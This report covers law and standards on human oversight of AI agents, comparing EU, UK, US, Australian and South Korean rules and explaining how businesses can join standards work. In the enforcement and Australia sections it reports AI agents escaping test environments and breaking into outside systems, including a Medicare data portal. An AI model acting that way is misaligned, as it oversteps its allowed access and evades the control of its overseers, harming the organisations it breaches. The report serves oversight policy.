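Article 14 sets goals but doesn't specify methods for meeting them. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing a standard to supply those methods, called prEN 18229-3 ("pr" marks a draft). Earlier plans combined human oversight with logging in part 1 of the same series, and some websites still describe it that way. The current draft of part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

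DIN, Germany's national standards body, lists the contents of part 3 in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and briefly describes its scope. Part 3 provides terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Only the headings and scope are free to read there, and DIN sells the full draft from €105.20, so what each clause requires can largely only be inferred.

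One heading in the draft, "Reaction timeframe", probably concerns whether a person can respond before harm occurs. If a recruitment agent sends rejections two seconds after ranking the applicants, nobody can read the ranking in time, and the provider would need to slow the agent down or choose another safeguard. It is unclear from the heading whether the draft sets any time limits.

Another clause is titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". An agent that blocks fraudulent card payments within milliseconds, for example, acts too fast for a person to step in. The clause suggests that the draft allows some systems where people can't intervene in real time. The draft may require automatic limits or a later review instead, but the contents list doesn't show which. A clause on "Overload and conflict" could deal with reviewers who get too many requests or disagree with each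 other.

The draft has three categories of oversight measure. Their likely meaning for the recruitment agent is:

| Heading | Likely meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A person checks the system's work afterwards | A recruiter reads a sample of each week's rejections |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The system calls a person when something needs attention | The agent pauses after rejecting every applicant from one university |
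| Continuous monitoring | A person watches while the system works | A recruiter follows the ranking live and can stop it |

The draft standard has no separate category for human approval before every action. Such approval could count as alert-triggered intervention if each proposed action raises an alert, but the standard probably won't require a human in the loop. The only heading that clearly points to blocking an output until someone has reviewed it is "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", in the part on remote biometric identification.

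The draft has two subclauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Testing would go further than the wording of Article 14. It could mean planting errors to see whether people catch them, or only checking the screen design. The two subclauses take up no more than a page, so they are unlikely to include a detailed test procedure with pass marks.

The draft lists separate functions for a person to disregard, override and reverse an output, and to move the system to a safe state. A recruiter might:

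- disregard the ranking and choose candidates without it,
- override it by changing a proposed rejection to an invitation,
- reverse a rejection that is already in the records,
- stop the agent without leaving a batch of emails half sent.

If the final standard has firm requirements for each function, a provider won't be able to rely on a stop button alone. Another clause, "Limitations on residual risk", covers measures that deployers carry out and may restrict how much risk a provider can leave for them to control. Such a restriction would partly answer Ben Green's objection that human oversight shifts the blame from the company that built a system to the person who reviews its output.

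DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the German comment period ended on 7 October. DIN still lists it as a draft, and the text may change when the European committee deals with the comments. CEN and CENELEC have adopted exceptional measures that let a draft go straight to publication after a positive vote at this stage, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. The two organisations were aiming to deliver the standards for the AI Act by the end of 2026.

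Even after publication, the standard will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. A supplier that advertises compliance with prEN 18229-3 today is therefore following a draft that gives it no special legal protection.

### When human involvement is real

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018 and covers agents at every risk level. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Typical examples are the automatic refusal of a loan or a job application. The article doesn't cover an agent's order for gloves, because the order doesn't decide anything about a person.

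An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore gives some power to the applicant or customer, whereas Article 14 gives power to someone who works for the deployer.

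Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee click yes on every decision as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

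The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because Article 22 would not have bound SCHUFA and the lender usually couldn't explain a score it had not calculated.

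This reasoning could apply to many agents. If a recruiter reads only the applications that an agent ranked highest, a court could well treat the rejection of every other applicant as an automated decision, and the company that produced the ranking might also be responsible for it.

The ruling leaves the boundary unclear because the Court did not specify how strongly someone has to rely on a score. A high rate of agreement with the agent doesn't settle the question either way. To show that its reviewers are really involved, a company should record what they saw, how long they took and when they departed from the recommendation. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged, although the Commission proposed relaxing it in a separate bill in November 2025.

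### Can the EU act on agents still in testing?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attackers and report serious incidents. After agents from several companies broke into outside systems during tests, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully" is an exaggeration, because Article 14 won't apply for at least another year and the Commission has to rely on the duties for models until then.

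The Commission maintains that the EU's AI rules are sufficient. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers must deal with systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. On this view, the rules apply even to a model that escaped while still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more resources and political support.

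Lawyers are less sure. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. A model that has never left the laboratory fits this badly. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

That exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape in which an agent breaks into a real company's servers affects the real world but doesn't fit that definition well, so the exclusion of real-world testing is an uncertain basis for a fine.

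The Commission probably has a better case if it concentrates on risk assessment. A company that already sells models in the EU has a continuing duty to manage their risks, and an escape can be evidence that it managed them badly. The power to restrict or recall a model is less useful, because nobody can recall a model that isn't for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and switched to another. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and possibly restricting models' internet access until the problems are fixed.

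Reporting has also been patchy. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the duty to report covered that incident, the Act applies to some events during testing. But the authorities have little chance to intervene in time if a company can ignore that duty for months.

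The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), they concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

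The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or January. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing their replies.

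On 16 November, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group argued in a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, that traditional guard rails "no longer suffice". They support strong enforcement of the AI Act but also want regulation to evolve with the technology. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the Commission called a joint statement from the two groups an unusual step on its news page.

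The advisers recommend stronger testing and human oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The last two criteria would cover some agents that fall outside the Act's oversight duties. For example, an agent that can delete a company's archives may be neither a safety component nor on the Annex III list. The advice is not binding, and the Commission would have to propose new legislation to create a general duty based on those criteria.

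## National rules outside the EU

Suppose an online lender's AI agent reads a loan application, checks the applicant's credit file and bank statements, and sends a refusal, all without an employee seeing it. The applicant's chances of getting a person to review the decision depend a lot on the country.

The UK, the US, Australia and South Korea have no law that requires a human veto over AI agents in general. Their binding rules mostly concern decisions about people, so they may apply when an agent refuses someone a loan but not when it deletes a company's archive.

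### The United Kingdom's four regulators

The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. Regulators apply the laws they already enforce, and four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the data protection regulator (ICO); and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

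On 30 October 2026, the four DRCF regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to "personal AI agents", the kind that consumers use, such as Meta's Muse. They hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of whoever deploys it. The statement's main subject would include an assistant that filled in the application for the borrower, but not the lender's agent.

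The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is more specific for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. A business is as responsible for its agent's actions as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

The CMA also advises businesses to have a human in the loop who is "actively checking that the AI agent is making correct decisions". But its examples describe a looser check, in which an experienced person regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers. A shop could review on Friday the refunds its agent refused on Monday. The agent doesn't wait for approval, so a business could follow this advice without giving anyone a veto.

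In October, the ICO similarly warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Financial firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the firm's duties, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

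Technology companies could also come under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, make payments easier or take investment decisions for consumers (examples from Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). The loan case could therefore involve two regulated companies, the lender and the provider of the borrower's assistant. If the assistant entered the wrong income, the lender's agent may have correctly applied its rules to false information.

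The four regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November about their joint work and what they expect of firms that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). They complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026) quotes this passage in *Latest Agentic Score* and criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. This criticism of the government is fair, because the regulators' work concentrates on consumers, and a wrongly refused benefit can be harder to put right than a wrong purchase.

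### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

The most important UK rule for the refused loan is section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D.

The new rules apply to a decision that meets two conditions:

- There is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.
- It has a legal effect on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

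A refused loan meets the second condition fairly easily. The ICO's older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or finances. Credit scoring is a typical example. An employee who almost always follows a credit score will therefore find it harder to show meaningful involvement.

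If nobody was meaningfully involved, the lender may still refuse the loan automatically, but it must give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO says the law has moved from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

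Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health. A fully automated decision that uses such data generally requires either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. A lender's conventional scoring program reads only the fields that somebody chose, but an agent reading bank statements may come across payments to a cancer clinic. If the agent uses those payments in automatically refusing a loan, the refusal may be unlawful even though the lender never meant to consider anyone's health.

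The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about these rules from 31 March to 29 May. Under the draft, a reviewer should take an active part and understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as taking part, because it happens before there is a decision to influence. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that the reviewer also needs real authority and must be able to override the output. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a person must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect. The same reasoning should apply to lenders.

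A lender can therefore comply either by having a competent person consider each refusal before it goes out or by letting the agent refuse and providing the four safeguards. Token approval is risky because, as under the EU's GDPR, the decision is still legally automated, and a lender that relies on it has not built the safeguards.

The ICO found much the same problem in recruitment. It spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and many said their tools merely supported human decisions. But according to Inside Privacy's summary, the evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement. Because the employers took part voluntarily, the finding can't show how common the problem is. Employers with something to hide were probably less likely to volunteer. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful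 human involvement inconsistently.

The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An approval button that nobody uses thoughtfully could pass this test, but not the test for a lender, which requires meaningful human involvement.

These rules could still change. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. The regulations could require a minimum standard of review or accept a fairly superficial one. The ICO will also use its guidance to develop a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (ICO, 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*). In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described that guidance as forthcoming. The ICO separately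 asked for evidence on agents until 20 November, including on security, logging and who is legally responsible for the data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that countries agree on a principle that people must always stay in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the proposal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

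Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction, which has little to do with loan applications. International principles would also not bind lenders unless governments wrote them into national law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants the principles to come before a British AI bill, so UK businesses will probably rely on existing law for some time.

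### The United States: no general federal rule

No general federal law in the US requires a person to approve, or be able to stop, an AI agent's actions. The federal practices for stopping agents are voluntary.

US federal lending law requires a lender to explain why it refused a loan, but does not require a person to review the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its regulations, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It also may not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. These duties are the same whether an employee or an AI agent refuses the loan.

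The explanation can still expose a mistake. An applicant who earns $90,000 and is told "income too low" knows that something went wrong. But the applicant then needs someone at the lender to look into it, which the Act doesn't guarantee.

States have gone further, leading to a dispute with the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so businesses must still follow them unless a court or Congress intervenes.

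### California's test for human involvement

California's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare.

The regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they:

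1. know how to interpret and use the output,
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employee who approves a refusal after reading only the agent's summary would probably fail the second part of California's test, and a junior employee who isn't allowed to overrule the agent would fail the third. The test is easier to apply than the UK's phrase because it specifies what the reviewer has to do. But neither the test nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum share of mistakes that the reviewer must catch.

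If the person passes the test, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Otherwise the business must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision, and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

California's list of significant decisions includes lending, but many refused borrowers won't benefit. The state's privacy law exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already covers, which includes most of what a lender collects from someone who wants a loan for personal or household use. California's rules are more likely to cover a sole trader who applies for a business loan.

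### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

The original law would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them respond. After an unfavourable decision on a matter such as a loan or a job, the deployer must explain the technology's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, but only as far as this is commercially reasonable.

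An online lender that refuses 50,000 applications a month might use that qualification to argue that it can't afford to review each contested refusal. If regulators accept this argument, the right will be weakest at the lenders where agents make the most decisions.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher rules.

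A right to human review would not have helped here, because the agent was not deciding anything about a patient and the Australian authorities had not deployed it. Only OpenAI could stop the agent. Rules for this kind of incident need to cover containment during tests and how soon a company must tell the organisation it has harmed.

Australia had considered a general duty of human oversight before the breach. In September 2024, the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including one requiring that people be able to control the system or intervene in it. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped that approach and relied mainly on existing laws.

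From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if they use software to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. An applicant refused a loan can then find out from the policy that the lender uses software in such decisions, but the rule gives them no right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

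### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one, and lists loan screening as a use that can qualify.

Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services based on it, to have people manage and supervise it. They must also manage its risks, protect users, keep records, and explain its results and main criteria as far as is technically possible. The supervision duty applies to the whole system, and the Act doesn't require an employee to approve each refusal, so a lender could probably comply with a human on the loop.

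A business that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large bank could regard such a fine as a minor expense, although a public order from a regulator may worry it more.

A separate law on credit information is likely to be more useful to the applicant. It lets people ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment, correct the data behind it and request a new calculation, though the lender can use software to make that calculation.

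### Who reviews the refused loan?

For a personal loan that an agent refuses without human involvement, the rules compare roughly as follows:

| | Who must review the refusal? | When? | Who is responsible for compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A person at the lender with the power to change it | Afterwards, if the applicant asks | The lender, with separate duties for senior managers under financial rules |
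| US federal law | Nobody | No review; reasons normally due within 30 days of a complete application | The lender |
| California | Usually nobody, because of the exemption for financial data | If the rules do apply, on appeal | The business that uses the technology |
| Colorado, from 2027 | A person, as far as commercially reasonable | Afterwards, if the applicant asks | Mainly the lender, as deployer |
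| Australia | Nobody under the new privacy rule | No review; the privacy policy must disclose the automation | The lender |
| South Korea | Nobody for each refusal, but a person must supervise the agent | While the agent is in use | The business that provides the AI or a service based on it |

None of these rules requires a person to approve a loan refusal before the applicant receives it. The UK comes closest, because a lender there can avoid the rules on automated decisions only by genuinely involving a person before it sends the refusal. Elsewhere, a person reviews the refusal only afterwards, if at all, when the applicant may already have lost the car or flat the loan was for.

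Review on request also misses most mistakes. Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly, and 10% of the people wrongly refused ask for a review. Even a perfect reviewer would correct only five of the 50 mistakes. The other 45 people may not know they can ask, or may try another lender. To find their cases, the lender would have to check a random sample of refusals itself.

The lender is mainly responsible in every row, so the applicant doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the scaffolding or the lender's instructions. However, being responsible for compliance doesn't necessarily mean the lender owes damages. In the UK, the applicant can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of data protection law, but may have no claim if a refusal followed all the rules, even if it was a poor decision.

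Liability further up the chain is less clear. If an update to the underlying model makes the agent misread payslips, the lender has to deal with the applicants and then try to recover its losses from its supplier, whose contract may exclude them. The company that developed the model may have no contract with the lender. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. A small lender can do little about this except negotiate its contract carefully and retest the agent after every update.

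## Where the standards are written and how a business can take part

Laws on human oversight leave many practical questions open, such as how much time a reviewer should get to stop an action. Standards may well answer some of these, and they are easier to influence than laws because outsiders can comment on the drafts and sometimes help write them. A business needs to know where each standard is being written and when to comment, because even a good comment has almost no effect at the wrong stage.

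People use the word "standard" loosely. At a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, speakers presented MCP, a protocol that Anthropic created, as a universal standard. ISO's narrower definition requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) uses that definition to distinguish standards from the voluntary guidelines that government agencies publish. Company protocols, formal standards and government guidelines can all affect how an agent asks for approval, but a business has to approach different organisations to change them.

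### From proposal to publication

Many international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for the UK and DIN for Germany. Companies have no vote. Countries that commit to active work on a committee are its participating members, and they have more say than the others. ISO divides the process into six stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Where a company can enter |
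|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Participating members vote for three months. A majority must approve, and at least five must support the work and nominate experts | Suggest the topic to its national body or offer an expert |
| 2. Working draft | A working group of experts agrees on a text | An employee can join if a national body nominates them |
| 3. Committee draft | Participating members comment and vote, in several rounds if necessary | Through its national committee |
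| 4. Public enquiry | All national members can vote within three months | Anyone can comment through their national body |
| 5. Final vote | The same members vote yes or no within two months | Too late for most changes |
| 6. Publication | ISO's central office publishes the text | Report problems for the next edition |

Experts in a working group act independently and do not represent their countries. Stage 2 is therefore the best time for an employee with practical experience to influence the wording, since nobody has voted on it yet.

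At stages 4 and 5, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 30 participating members and ten other countries vote. If 22 participating members vote yes, the draft meets the first condition. But if the other eight participating members and four of the other countries vote no, 12 of the 40 votes (30%) are against and the draft fails.

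National bodies base their votes at the enquiry stage on the comments they receive. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Norwegian training course on standards work from Standard Norge, explains that a country must give a technical reason for voting no, but not for voting yes. A business that wants its country to oppose a draft should therefore provide that reason. The course also teaches that a country that votes yes at the enquiry should do so again in the final vote unless the text has changed substantially. The public enquiry is therefore usually the last real chance to change a standard.

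ISO/IEC 42105, a planned guide to human oversight that extends TS 8200, shows how long this can take. DIN, the standards catalogue Genorma and Serbia's standards institute, ISS, each have a page on it titled *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. Together they give these dates:

- 21 August 2023: the project began.
- 20 December 2024: the vote on the committee draft opened.
- 24 November 2025: the public enquiry opened.

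The German comment period ended on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's page on the draft (2025). The public therefore had 12 weeks to comment on a text that experts had worked on for 27 months.

A company that wants to get involved earlier could look at ISO/IEC 25880, on how organisations should arrange work between people and AI systems. ISO's *Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* lists it as an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. The standard covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, so a deployer's experience is relevant.

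Standards bodies generally review their published standards at least once every five years, and AI standards will probably need more frequent updates, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*. A business that finds a requirement unworkable should keep a record of the problem for the next review.

### The faster European process

CEN and CENELEC use similar stages, and their joint AI committee is JTC 21. National standards bodies vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. During the public enquiry, anyone in a member country who has an interest in a draft can comment on it, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains the procedure. The UK is still a member, so British firms can comment on draft standards for the EU AI Act.

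The human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, moved much faster than ISO/IEC 42105. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026) records it as a newly approved project on 11 March 2026, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 30 July as the draft's publication date. The earlier plans for part 1 of the series gave the experts a head start.

The faster process can delay changes that people request in their comments. The committee normally deals with comments from the enquiry before the final vote, but the exceptional measures for AI Act standards let a draft skip that vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments would then go into the next version, which JTC 21 will start preparing immediately after publication.

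If CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote on prEN 18229-3, even an excellent comment from September 2026 may not change the first edition. A company that missed the German deadline of 7 October has therefore lost less than it might think, and should prepare for the second edition. Skipping the vote also gives more influence to working group members, who can still comment before the public sees a draft.

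Another AI Act standard gives a rough idea of the timing. The public enquiry on prEN 18286, which covers providers' quality management, ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. On 19 October 2026, just under a year after the enquiry began, the Commission announced that it had cited the finished standard in the Official Journal, the first harmonised standard of its kind (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). At the same pace, the oversight standard would be cited around July 2027, a few months before Article 14 starts to apply. But one precedent is weak evidence, and human oversight may well be more controversial than quality management.

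A separate European standard for AI agents is likely to take longer. In September 2025, the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board postponed new AI proposals that are not directly linked to the Commission's request for AI Act standards. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) adds that working groups must first finish dealing with comments on the requested standards. For now, a business that wants rules for agents in a European standard would do better to suggest changes to the existing drafts. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission has also proposed reforms that would speed up standards work in general and give smaller companies more representation.

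### Joining a national committee

Each national body has committees that follow the international and European work, send experts to working groups and decide how the country votes. BSI's AI committee is ART/1. At DIN, one working group on trustworthiness covers both the European oversight draft and ISO/IEC 42105, so a single seat gives a German company access to both.

BSI charges its committee members nothing, but it usually expects an organisation, often a trade association, to nominate them. DIN charges most members an annual fee, typically above €1,000, and a small company can ask about reductions before it applies. For most companies, staff time costs more than the fee. An ordinary member attends a few meetings a year and reads long drafts beforehand, while an expert who writes text in an international working group may need several days a month.

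Commenting on a draft is much cheaper than joining. Both bodies normally let registered users read a draft online for free while it is open for comment. On BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page, people can comment directly, email a completed template, or sign up for a weekly email about changes.

That page showed only four comments in August 2026, though more may have arrived later, and committee members can comment in other ways. With so few comments, a single well-argued one can probably stand out much more easily than in a big government consultation.

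### NIST's consultations and workshops

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Taking part is free, and NIST consulted in several ways during the initiative's first months.

Anyone could respond to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which appeared in the US government's official journal on 8 January and closed for comments on 9 March. NIST wanted concrete examples, case studies and recommendations it could act on (ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026)). More than 930 organisations and individuals replied, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

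NIST then condensed the replies into *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which found wide agreement that agents create new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that familiar cybersecurity practices need adapting. The summary is so broad that a small company can't easily tell whether its comment had any effect. A comment with unusual data probably has a better chance of having an effect than one that repeats hundreds of others.

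The listening sessions were smaller, with limited places, and took place online in April. Organisations in healthcare, finance and education applied by describing, in no more than a page, what had held back their use of AI (NIST, *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*). The sessions suited deployers well because NIST asked about practical difficulties, such as buying and integrating a system, and applicants didn't need to know anything about standards.

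Workshops reach more people. The May workshop on incident management had over 400 participants, and NIST published a report on it in November. With that many people, most participants probably learn more than they contribute.

The work on agents' identities began with a concept paper, which received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The original deadline for comments was 2 April, but NCCoE now accepts them continuously and invites professionals to join a "community of interest" that advises the project. If the project goes ahead, companies may also be able to become collaborators. Collaborators on NCCoE projects sign a research agreement and supply hardware, software or expertise, according to NIST's *NCCoE Project Portfolio* (2026). A dental practice would have little to gain from such an agreement, but it suits a company that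 sells identity software. SpruceID, which makes digital credentials, offered to collaborate on demonstration projects when it published its comments to NIST.

NIST's "zero drafts" project has the most direct link to formal standards. NIST writes a thorough first draft with public input, then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. It has chosen two topics so far, AI testing and the public documentation of AI systems. Comments on the documentation draft closed on 16 September 2026, but NIST still welcomes suggestions on testing and on topics for future drafts. Organisations can also offer to host a listening session.

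A business could suggest approval steps for agents as a topic for a standard, though a draft is unlikely soon. In March, NIST listed the design of human-AI interaction for decision-making among the topics that need significant foundational work before anyone can standardise them. Figures on how reviewers behave in ordinary work would help with that foundational work, and may be more useful to NIST at this stage than a proposed rule.

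Two other NIST drafts are open for comment in December 2026. One is a guide to attacks on AI agents and defenses against them, with comments due by 18 December (NIST, 2026). The other, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), covers measuring how much AI improves what people can do and has little to do with vetoes. Its deadline is 22 February 2027. Comments to NIST often become public, so a company should leave out trade secrets and customers' names.

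### IEEE and the groups behind the protocols

IEEE, an international association of engineers, writes standards through working groups. In many of these groups people take part as individuals, while in others each company has one vote. Anyone can usually attend the groups for individuals, but to vote on the finished draft they must join IEEE's standards association or pay a fee for that ballot. An existing standard, IEEE 7009, covers fail-safe design for autonomous systems, which is close to the problem of bringing a stopped agent to a safe state.

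The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the OAuth standard, has no members and takes no formal votes. People join a mailing list as individuals, and working group chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus". A newcomer can object to a draft by email on the first day, but the discussion is very technical, and an objection carries more weight from someone who has built the feature.

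The OpenID Foundation develops standards for signing in and runs a group on identity for AI agents. People can contribute without paying if they sign an agreement on intellectual property, and paying members vote on the final specifications. A company should have a lawyer read such an agreement first, because it can affect the company's patents.

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has looked after MCP since December 2025. Companies pay for membership and a role in governance, but anyone can report a problem or propose a change on MCP's public GitHub pages. A proposal needs support from one of the project's maintainers to advance. The foundation also has working groups on the governance of agents. Not all its members are software companies; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, says in *NIST RFI Response* that it is a member.

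These groups can change how products work within months, long before a formal standard appears. For example, if MCP required clients to show whether an action can be undone, many approval screens would improve at once. A business that only uses agents will rarely have an engineer to spare for this work, but it can ask its supplier to raise the problem with the group.

### Case studies, consultations and sandboxes

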